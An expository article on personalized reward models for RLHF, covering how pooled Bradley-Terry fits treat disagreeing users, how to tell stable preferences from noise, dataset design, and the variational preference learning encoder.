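# Learning reward models for users with different preferences, and testing whether they improve what a model writes

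## Why one reward function misrepresents people who disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that it produces answers people prefer. Before this step, the model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, which does not by itself make its answers useful. Nobody can write down a complete rule for usefulness, but people can compare two answers and pick the better one. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical score, then adjusts the model to raise that score. Developers now use many other techniques at this stage of training, and according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), this field grew around the core methods of RLHF.

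The usual practice is to fit one reward function to everyone's pooled choices. This works well enough when people want the same thing, but a single function has to favor some people over others when their preferences differ.

### From choices to a score

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and trained GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs (nine responses give 36), and each pair is a comparison, in which one person chose one response and rejected the other. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response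 and returns a single number, the reward. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model toward responses with higher rewards. The language model in this role is called the policy, the general term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions.

Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption about how a choice depends on the rewards. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing response A over response B to a prompt x is

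$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each is chosen half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is chosen 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 is chosen 95% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them.

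Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the resulting logistic loss as a sum over all comparisons, where $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\Big).$$

A pair adds almost nothing to this sum when the reward model orders it correctly by a wide margin, but adds roughly the size of the margin when the model orders it wrongly by a wide margin.

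The function r depends only on the prompt x and the response y, not on the person choosing. Fitted to all users' comparisons at once, it is a global reward model. A personalized reward model, r(x, y, z), also takes a user vector z, a list of numbers that represents a person's unstated preferences and is inferred from their own comparisons. The vector is a latent variable because it is not observed directly.

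### What pooling does to a divided population

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, illustrate the trouble with users who disagree about how much detail an answer should have. Suppose that 60% of users always prefer the brief answer, that 40% always prefer the detailed one, and that everyone supplies the same number of comparisons. Write d for the reward of the brief answer minus the reward of the detailed one. The average loss per comparison is then

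$$-0.6\,\ln\sigma(d) - 0.4\,\ln\sigma(-d),$$

and its slope is σ(d) − 0.6. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, at σ(d) = 0.6, which gives d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

A reward difference of 0.41 describes a person who picks the brief answer 60% of the time. Nobody in this population does that, though a population in which everyone did would produce the same pooled fit. Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. Since the brief answer always gets the higher reward, ranking accuracy is 60% overall, 100% for the majority and 0% for the minority. More data will not help, because a global reward model must rank the two answers the same way for everyone, and the opposite ranking would score 40%. A reward model that takes the user into account can reach 100% for both groups.

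The margin of 0.41 looks like a mild preference, but training can amplify it. In the standard formulation, training maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal solution, which multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and then normalizes, where β sets how hard training pushes toward high reward. If the starting model writes brief and detailed answers equally often, the trained policy writes the brief answer 60% of the time with β = 1 and 88% of the time with β = 5. With β = 10 it does so 98% of the time, so the 40% of users who wanted detail almost never get it.

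Many developers also collect several judgments on each pair and keep only the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. If five randomly drawn users judged each pair in the example, the majority would favor the brief answer 68% of the time, and the fitted reward difference would rise from 0.41 to about 0.77.

When there are more than two candidate responses, Halpern and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry model fit to pooled comparisons ranks them by their Borda score from voting theory, given unlimited comparisons and complete freedom to assign rewards. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Because this score favors responses that are widely acceptable, a bland answer that nobody much minds can rank above a distinctive one that some people love and others reject.

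Real annotators often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual judgments behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, each with at least three annotators per pair. After setting aside cases where the annotators reported only ties or slight preferences, the paper finds opposed preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Bradley-Terry reward models trained on each dataset predicted similar reward gaps for pairs that divided the annotators and pairs on which they agreed, even when the training data included every individual judgment. This is worse than the arithmetic above would suggest, since an ideal fit to all the judgments would predict a narrow gap on a divided pair.

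However, Ouyang and colleagues found that pooling preferences did little harm when they trained InstructGPT. They split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models' ranking accuracy was 69.6% on the unseen contractors and 72.4% on the contractors whose choices they were trained on. But OpenAI had selected these contractors partly for their agreement with its own researchers, so their choices will understate how much the public disagrees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to one particular group, and suggested that later models might adapt to the preferences of different groups.

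### Which disagreements call for a personalized reward

Two people can make opposite choices even when they have the same preferences. One of them may have made a random error, such as misreading an answer or clicking carelessly, and would choose differently if asked again. The question may also be unclear, because the instructions don't explain what counts as better or the prompt can be read in two ways. A personalized reward is the right response only when people want different things and their preferences are stable.

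Other problems are easier to fix. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends retraining or filtering out annotators who make errors, and rewriting ambiguous instructions. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) likewise treats mistakes and vague guidelines as noise to remove, and differences that come from people's beliefs and experience as signal to keep. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes systematic from random variation, which is the practical distinction for a reward model because it can learn only from systematic variation.

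Preference judgments contain more random error than one might expect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

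A person would repeat 68% of their choices if they departed from a settled preference one time in five, independently each time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Two people with identical tastes and the same error rate would also agree with each other 68% of the time. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The tasks were different and ten people is a small sample, but an agreement rate of that size does not prove that people want different things. To show a stable difference, researchers need to see the same person choose consistently.

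People's scores can also be unstable for reasons other than carelessness. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for model responses. They found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored, and in 136 of them (20%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the first person had no preference to report, and that the second formed a judgment on the spot, sometimes finding the answer balanced and sometimes evasive. A user vector fitted to a few such scores would treat chance variation as a preference.

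Unclear questions are harder to catch because each annotator may still give the same answers when retested. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. If the designers wanted a judgment of one particular quality, they need a clearer question, because separate rewards for the three annotators would preserve the misunderstanding.

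Zhang and colleagues read samples of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and assigned causes, often several to a pair. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, an underspecified prompt in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, in 14% and 24%. The researchers concluded that most disagreement comes from individual preferences. That is plausible for something like length, but they inferred the causes from the text of the pairs and didn't ask the annotators to choose again. The PRISM results don't refute their conclusion either. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 57% of cases to absent preferences, but they considered only 44 repeated ratings that already differed by 15 points or more, so the figure can't be applied to annotations in general. The share of disagreement that is both personal and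 stable is still uncertain, and it surely varies with the kind of prompt.

A common way to account for differences between annotators is to give each one a "rationality" parameter, a single number that scales the reward difference up for reliable people and down for erratic ones. This isn't enough for personalization, because a positive scale can make a preference look stronger or weaker but cannot turn a preference for brevity into a preference for detail. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also objects that the number stays fixed across all contexts, and warns that ignoring differences between annotators can bias the estimated reward.

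### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment is the wider aim of building AI systems that can represent a diversity of human values and perspectives. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a specified perspective. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some reference population would.

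Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply all three to whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton response would cover the cases for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions, and for keeping the present access. A steerable model told to put access for people with limited mobility first would answer according to that priority. If the population split 50%, 30% and 20% among the three positions, a distributional model would give each answer in those proportions.

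Personalized rewards roughly fit the steerable form of pluralistic alignment, with the individual user as the perspective. Sorensen and colleagues mean attributes that someone can name, such as a culture or a school of thought, while a user vector encodes preferences that nobody has named. Wu and Bodhwani go further and treat individual personalization as related to pluralistic alignment but separate from it, because predicting one user's preferences does not show that a system represents the disagreements in a population.

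These aims lead to different results in the brief-or-detailed example. A model that matched the population's distribution, regardless of who was asking, would write brief answers 60% of the time and suit its user in only 52% of cases (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% if it always wrote brief answers. A model that presented both versions would give everyone a long answer, including people who wanted a short one. Steering to the user would suit everyone here, provided that the system can identify which kind of answer each user prefers. Designers must also decide which preferences they are willing to serve, a limit that Sorensen and colleagues point out for steerable models in general.

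### Using a reward and testing it

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) names two typical ways to use a reward model's scores. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters so that high-reward responses become more probable. Best-of-N sampling does not change the parameters. Instead, the policy generates N responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023).

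Reward-guided decoding also leaves the policy unchanged, but it acts while the response is still being written. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, define the score of a candidate next token v as

$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r(v \mid x, y_{<t}, z),$$

where π is the policy's own probability, $y_{<t}$ is the response so far, and λ is the weight on the personalized reward. The system picks the candidate with the highest total. Rezk and colleagues favor this route for personalization because training a separate policy for every user would cost too much.

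These uses can fail in different ways, but all of them risk overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. In-context learning puts examples of a user's past choices into the prompt instead of using a reward model, and it changes no parameters.

Researchers test a personalized reward on a new person by splitting that person's comparisons into a support set, used to infer the user vector, and a held-out query set. They usually measure ranking accuracy on the query set. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cautions that this accuracy can be misleading when the test pairs differ from the responses the current policy produces.

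Rezk and colleagues also measure policy accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the scoring rule used during generation ranks the chosen response higher. This can differ from the reward model's accuracy. Suppose a user prefers a brief answer to a detailed one. The reward model favors the brief answer by 0.41, but the policy's log-probability favors the detailed answer by 1. If the scoring rule weights the two equally (λ = 1), it favors the detailed answer by 0.59, so it ranks the pair wrongly even though the reward model ranks it correctly.

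The designers of such a system first collect comparisons and record who made each one. They then fit a reward function that can vary from person to person, and adapt it to a new user with that user's support set. Finally, they test how well it ranks responses in the query set, and then test the responses that the policy writes.

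## Collecting comparisons that can show how people differ

A dataset for personalization has to record who made each choice, along with the prompt, the two responses and the choice itself. Otherwise, many of the differences between people are lost, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't recover them. Developers therefore need to decide what to record before they start collecting.

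### What a pooled fit does with hidden differences

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, unstated goals or random error. The paper proves that a pooled Bradley-Terry fit produces the Borda ranking described in the previous section, whatever the hidden context is. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of the field, treats this result as established.

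The proof uses the fact that, at the lowest loss, the model's predicted win rate for each response, averaged over its rivals, equals the win rate in the data. A response's predicted win rate rises with its reward, so the response that wins more often must have the higher reward.

Win rates take no account of how strongly people feel, so this ranking can depart from the one that average reward would give. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with three responses:

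| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Reward for 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Reward for 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average reward | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda score (average win rate against the other two) | 60% | 65% | 25% |

Response A has by far the highest average reward, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But B has the best Borda score because 90% of people prefer it to C. An ideal Bradley-Terry fit gives B a reward about 0.15 higher than A's, although only 30% of people like B best.

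The ranking also depends on which responses the developers offer, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues point out in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025). In the example, B leads only if C makes up more than a quarter of the sampled responses. If C appears less often, A comes first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, using rewards they estimated for groups of respondents. Changing how often each option appeared could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%), and it changed the top option for 136.

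Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled ranking matches average reward when hidden context adds independent random variation with the same distribution to every response. In general, however, no method can recover average reward from comparisons alone. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half. B has the higher average. If B is worth 1 and −3 instead, A has the higher average, but people's choices split evenly in both cases. This is less of a problem for personalization, which only has to rank responses for one person at a time.

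### Reward models that represent disagreement

The remedy in *Distributional Preference Learning* is to give each response a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. The mean-and-variance version gives response A a normal distribution with mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $s_A$. It treats the rewards of A and B as independent draws, so the loss when someone chooses A over B is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

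where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If people choose inconsistently, the model can fit their choices by widening the distributions as well as by narrowing the gap between the means.

The categorical version fixes evenly spaced reward values and learns a probability for each one. It can represent a response that people either love or hate as a distribution with one peak at each end. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a reward drawn for the chosen response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response, with ties counting as half.

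Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset. Annotators judged half of its comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The researchers measured r², the share of the variation in reward that the response accounts for. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. For the categorical model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower r² on the combined data shows that both versions detected the mixture of criteria, although they had no labels for which criterion applied to each comparison.

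The extra information can help a reward model reject harmful responses. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response to the safe one 25.1% of the time. The categorical model did so 13.4% of the time when the researchers scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalizes responses that divide opinion. It was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model at judging helpfulness (66.2% versus 68.2%).

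But neither version takes the user as an input. As Poddar and colleagues note, such a model can represent uncertainty about a reward but cannot predict the reward for a particular person. In the brief-or-detailed example, it would give both answers wide distributions and rank them the same way for everyone. A wide distribution also doesn't prove that tastes differ, since random error can widen it too.

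### Why anonymous answers cannot separate taste from chance

Suppose that choices between a brief answer and a detailed one split 50/50. Half the people may firmly prefer brief answers and the other half detailed ones, or everyone may be choosing at random. If the dataset holds one anonymous choice per person, these two cases can't be told apart, however large the sample. Asking the same people again distinguishes the cases, because people with firm preferences repeat their choice 100% of the time and random choosers repeat theirs only 50% of the time.

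Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a general result. They code each underlying response to a question as +1 for one answer, −1 for the other, and 0 for no choice between them, such as a tie or a refusal. If the form forces a choice, they assume that a person whose response is 0 picks either answer with equal probability. Three quantities then describe the population:

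- μ is the average response, which measures the overall lean toward one answer.
- τ is persistent disagreement. It is the variance, across people, of each person's own average response.
- α is the share of responses that are neither +1 nor −1.

Anonymous forced choices determine μ, since the share choosing the first answer is (1 + μ)/2. Unless the result is unanimous, they don't determine τ or α, which can take any values that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². For example, a 60/40 split gives μ = 0.2. If everyone has a definite response (α = 0), persistent disagreement (τ) could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.96.

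Repeated answers determine τ. If $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are one person's two answers to the same question, coded +1 or −1, then

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y_1Y_2] - \mu^2 = 2\,(D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}}),$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is the probability that two different people disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the probability that one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. Four populations that all split 50/50 show how this works:

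| Population | Two people agree | A person repeats their choice | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm camps | 50% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Two camps whose members err one time in five | 50% | 68% | 0.36 | 0 |
| Everyone has a fleeting preference, at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form forces a choice | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |

Repeating comparisons cannot distinguish the last two populations, but letting people abstain can, because the share who abstain gives α directly. Without repeats, τ remains unknown, so a study needs both to determine all three quantities.

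A high τ is a reason to personalize, and a high α is a reason to ask a clearer question or allow ties. If both are low, the developer can average out the noise. Saravanan and colleagues prove that when two populations produce the same anonymous data, any test based on that data must be wrong at least half the time for one of the populations.

The formula requires both disagreement rates to come from the same questions and the same population. The retest rate and the InstructGPT contractors' agreement rate in the previous section came from different tasks, so they cannot be combined. The formula also assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their stable preference. If people remember their first answers and repeat them for consistency, the estimate of τ will be too high, so the second round should take place days later, without showing people their earlier answers.

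Measuring τ for every question would require a lot of data. Saravanan and colleagues give sample sizes that are enough to decide whether to personalize, denoise or ask again. If τ and α both lie at least 0.2 from the decision thresholds, being 95% sure about one question takes about 3,800 repeated pairs, 15,300 anonymous answers and 240 answers with abstention allowed. These are worst-case bounds, and in their simulations 512 anonymous answers, at most 64 repeated pairs and at most 64 answers with abstention allowed worked reliably for each question. Averaging the disagreement gap over many questions takes far fewer answers per question and still shows how much persistent disagreement the dataset contains overall.

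Shirali and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the reward function itself. They prove that, without information about the annotators, no M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance across people in the reward difference between two responses. An M-estimator fits its parameters by minimizing an average loss over the data, as nearly all reward models do, and a consistent estimate approaches the true value as the data grow. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 50/50 split could come from a population where everyone's reward difference is 0, which has a variance of 0, or from one where half the people have a difference of +5 and half have −5, which has a variance of 25. An estimator given only anonymous choices has to give the same answer for both.

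Shirali and colleagues estimate how much people's preferences vary using only pairs of comparisons known to come from the same person, even if the two comparisons are about different prompts. They train a model to predict the probability that one person makes both choices, then evaluate it with the same comparison in both positions. If everyone chooses at random, the probability of choosing the brief answer twice is 25%, but if half the people always choose it and half never do, the probability is 50%. The excess over 25% measures how much people's choice probabilities vary, and dividing it by the squared slope of the logistic function gives an approximate variance of rewards. The researchers aimed to improve a single policy for everyone, but a personalized reward model also relies on knowing which choices came from the same person.

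### Methods that learn from unlabeled crowds

Two methods appear to get around these limits by learning about different preferences from anonymous comparisons. Both do so by adding assumptions.

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated two annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee. A program picked one of them at random, offered two cups at random temperatures, and recorded the choice but not the annotator. A model that assumed a single annotator learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither enjoys. A mixture of two preference models fitted to the same data recovered both annotators' tastes without identifiers.

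The mixture could do this because it was restricted to exactly two groups, each choosing according to the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, the odds of preferring A to B multiplied by the odds of preferring B to C equal the odds of preferring A to C. In the three-response example above, 60% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, which are odds of 1.5 and 9. A single Bradley-Terry reward would imply odds of 13.5 for A over C, or a 93% preference. The actual figure is 60%, so no single Bradley-Terry reward fits all three percentages. A mixture model uses such discrepancies across many pairs to separate the groups.

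However, the discrepancies can cancel. If two equally large groups have exactly opposite rewards, every pair splits 50/50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. Even a mixture model with the right number of groups cannot then recover their tastes. The coffee experiment avoided this symmetry by making the groups unequal, at 40% and 60%. It also used 32,768 comparisons on a scale with only one dimension.

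Dumoulin and colleagues also tried a language task with two simulated annotators, one favoring short sentences and the other long ones. The usual single-annotator model produced many medium-length sentences, which matched neither preference. The mixture approach failed to separate the annotators this time. The researchers consider finding groups of annotators without labels an open problem, and needing to know the number of groups in advance an important drawback.

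The second method is Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L), from Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*. They designed it for simulated driving and robot tasks, where people compare trajectories, meaning recordings of behavior over time. P3L assumes that everyone's preferences are roughly linear along a few shared directions. It works in four steps:

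1. An encoder turns each trajectory into a vector. The anonymous version of P3L trains this encoder on the trajectories alone, without using the choices.
2. For every comparison, the method subtracts the rejected trajectory's vector from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, then extracts a few directions from these differences. P3L keeps each direction and its opposite, since one user may want more of what another wants less of.
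3. A new user makes some comparisons, and each direction gets a weight according to how well it predicts them.
4. The user's reward for a trajectory is the weighted sum of its positions along the directions, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to raise that reward.

P3L uses the crowd data to find which directions to consider and the new user's own labeled comparisons to learn that user's preference, so it does not contradict the impossibility results. The crowd's choices have little influence on the directions. Reversing a choice only flips the sign of a difference vector, and a vector and its opposite contribute equally to the spread that PCA measures. The choices affect the directions only through the average vector, which PCA normally subtracts first. The directions mostly reflect how the trajectories being compared differed, so the method can work only if those differences include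 what users care about.

Kalra and colleagues tested P3L with two to five simulated users per task, each pursuing a different objective. They compared it with a global reward model and with variational preference learning (VPL), a method from Poddar and colleagues that infers a user vector and requires annotator identifiers. They also built a version of P3L that uses identifiers to train its encoder. The table gives average ranking accuracy on held-out comparisons:

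| Task (simulated users) | Global reward model | VPL | P3L, anonymous | P3L with identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving (3) | 70.2% | 66.7% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
| Robot arm reaching targets (4) | 54.7% | 52.0% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Humanoid movement (5) | 76.3% | 74.9% | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| Robot in a kitchen (2) | 50.0% | 50.4% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
| Robot in a kitchen (4) | 55.3% | 51.7% | 72.2% | 78.4% |

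Anonymous P3L beat both baselines on every task, but its trained policies did less well. In the kitchen with two users, it ranked 90.4% of comparisons correctly, yet its policies completed the user's preferred task only 33% of the time, compared with 83% for the version with identifiers. With four users, the success rates were 5% for the anonymous version and 66% for the version with identifiers.

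New users also had to answer many questions, with adaptation sets ranging from 15 comparisons in the simplest kitchen to 250 for the humanoid. Kalra and colleagues have shown that anonymous feedback can support personalization in small simulated worlds. Language is harder because people's tastes in text may not vary along a few linear dimensions, and few people would answer 250 questions to set up a chatbot.

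### Choosing what to collect

The easiest improvement is to keep an annotator identifier with every comparison. A random code is enough to link a person's choices without revealing who they are. Poddar and colleagues say that the only extra data their method needs is a set of comparisons from the same annotator, which is easy to get when annotators work in batches. If developers discard the codes before releasing a dataset, others can't group its comparisons by annotator.

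Each person also has to make several comparisons. Two per person can reveal how much a population varies, but they provide little information about any individual. Suppose someone prefers brief answers but chooses against that preference one time in five. The majority of their choices will reflect the preference 80% of the time after one comparison, 90% after three, 94% after five and 98% after nine. Learning about several preferences at once takes more comparisons, unless the preferences are correlated.

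A few of the questions should be repeats. Saravanan and colleagues intend to use repeated answers for a smaller calibration set and single answers for most of the data. The calibration set can also include a "no preference" option. This set would show whether the disagreement is stable enough to justify a personalized reward model before anyone trains one.

These comparisons are informative only if the candidate responses differ in ways that people care about. For example, a choice between two brief answers doesn't show whether someone likes detail. If only one pair in ten contrasts a brief answer with a detailed one, there is a 35% chance that a person who makes ten comparisons will never see such a pair. Sampling the same model twice often gives two similar answers, so developers may need to prompt for contrasting ones. Researchers at Meta did this for Community Alignment, a dataset of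 comparisons by people in five countries. The contrasts should be matters of taste, because if one response is simply better, everyone will choose it and the comparison won't show how people differ.

The last decision is how to divide the data for testing. Seen users are people whose comparisons helped train the reward model. Unseen users are absent from the training data, so the system has to adapt to each of them from a support set. Holding out prompts tests whether the model can judge new responses for seen users, but some users must be held out entirely to test whether the system can learn a new person's preferences. The test prompts for those users should also be new. Otherwise the model may do well by memorizing which responses were popular.

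*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compares a personalized method called PAL with a non-personalized, global reward model on PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for model responses. PAL was more accurate for users in its training data (70.8% versus 64.0%) but slightly less accurate for other users (59.0% versus 61.0%). Other papers report different accuracies on PRISM, but comparing methods within one study avoids many differences in setup.

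### The datasets behind later results

Research on personalized reward models repeatedly uses five datasets. Three use simulated users, and the other two, Reddit TLDR and PRISM, contain the choices of real people.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on two language tasks, Pets and UltraFeedback-P. Pets contains short texts about different animals, and its simulated users differ in which animals they like. UltraFeedback-P reuses a public collection of responses that GPT-4 had rated on several qualities. Each simulated user chooses responses according to one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, and the task has versions with two and four types of user.

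A model can do well on such data by identifying each user's type. If there are two types and users choose without error, a single comparison on which the types disagree is enough to identify a user's type. With four types, two well-chosen comparisons can be enough. High accuracy is a useful first check that a method can separate a few clear groups, but it doesn't show that the method can handle gradual differences or inconsistent people.

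PersonalLLM has many more simulated users. It contains 10,402 prompts, each with responses from eight language models. Ten existing reward models have scored every response. A simulated user is a set of ten weights, and the user's reward for a response is the weighted sum of its ten scores. Bose and colleagues generated 2,000 users this way and varied how much the users differed. In the most diverse setting, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model.

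This setup is easy in several ways. The users never make mistakes, and their rewards are exact weighted sums of a few shared scores, which is the structure that some personalized methods assume. Bose and colleagues paired each user's highest-scoring response with their lowest-scoring one, so users never had to choose between responses with similar scores. Even with the most diverse users, a global reward model ranked 86.4% of pairs correctly. The ten reward models evidently give the same responses the highest and lowest scores most of the time, which leaves little room for personalization to help.

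Reddit TLDR consists of Reddit posts with two summaries each and an identified worker's choice between them. Bose and colleagues kept the 40 workers who had made at least 50 comparisons. These workers averaged about 4,000 comparisons each, so the dataset has a lot of detail about a few people. A global reward model trained on 150 comparisons from each seen worker reached 63.7%, far below its result on PersonalLLM. Real people's mistakes and disagreements lower any model's score.

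PRISM has the opposite shape. It covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. After removing people with fewer than six conversations, Bose and colleagues had 1,286 users with about seven conversations each. They used half of each person's conversations for training or adaptation and the rest for testing:

| Dataset | Who made the choices | Seen users | Unseen users | Comparisons per seen user | Support set per unseen user |
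|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Simulated users | 1,000 | 1,000 | 45 | 9 |
| Reddit TLDR | Workers | 20 | 20 | 100 or 150 | 50 |
| PRISM | Participants in 75 countries | 643 | 643 | 3.84 on average | 3.87 on average |

PRISM is the closest of the five to a real chatbot's situation, with many users and little information about each, but it is also the hardest to learn from. Fewer than four comparisons per person leave little chance to average out errors, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that PRISM participants often gave quite different scores to near-identical exchanges. Participants also held their own conversations, so two people rarely judged the same responses. If one person's choices look unusual, the cause may be their taste or the subject they were discussing.

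The two real datasets therefore test different things. Reddit TLDR can show whether a method learns a person's preferences when it has plenty of data on that person, but 20 unseen workers are too few to represent a population. PRISM can be used to test whether a method transfers to hundreds of new people, though low accuracy may be due as much to the shortage of data per person as to a weakness in the method. Newer benchmarks such as Pref-LaMP and Personalized RewardBench are designed specifically for evaluation.

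## Inferring a user vector with an encoder

Suppose a new user has made eight comparisons, and a personalized reward model has to turn them into a user vector. One way is to search for the vector that best explains the eight choices, which means running an optimization for every user. Another is to train an encoder, a second network that reads the comparisons and outputs the vector directly. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this, so adapting to a new user takes one pass through the encoder and changes no parameters.

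### From comparisons to a score

The version of VPL for language models works in five steps:

1. A pretrained language model reads a prompt together with one response. VPL keeps the model's internal representation of the last token, a list of numbers called an embedding.
2. A small network takes the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses in a pair and outputs one vector for that comparison. The order of the two inputs shows which response the user chose.
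3. A self-attention layer combines the vectors from all the user's comparisons. It weights each comparison in light of the others, so an uninformative one can count for less.
4. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each dimension of the user vector. VPL then draws the user vector z at random from the normal distribution with that mean and variance.
5. A second network, the scorer, takes z and the embedding of a new response, and returns the reward r(x, y, z).

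The encoder and the scorer train together. The user vector has 512 dimensions when the language model is GPT-2 and 1,024 when it is Llama2-7b. Poddar and colleagues found that on larger datasets the encoder learned well only if they repeated each training comparison four or eight times, each time with a different support set from the same user.

The encoder outputs a distribution because a few comparisons leave the user vector uncertain, and the variance can represent that uncertainty. A system can also use the variance to pick the most informative questions to ask. A single vector is often enough for scoring. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a later implementation of VPL that sets the variance to zero during evaluation and uses the mean as the user vector.

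### The training objective

Given z, the probability that a user chooses y⁺ over y⁻ follows the Bradley-Terry model with the personalized rewards. Ideally, training would average this probability over every possible z, but that integral is intractable. VPL instead maximizes a quantity called the evidence lower bound. For a user with support set D and a comparison to predict, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+,z) - r(x,y^-,z)\big)\Big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

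Here q is the distribution the encoder outputs, and p is the prior over user vectors, assumed before any comparisons are available and usually a standard normal distribution. The weight β is 1 in the original derivation, but researchers tune it in practice.

The first term, the likelihood, is high when user vectors drawn from q lead the scorer to predict the user's choices confidently and correctly. Only this term pushes the encoder to store information about the user in z.

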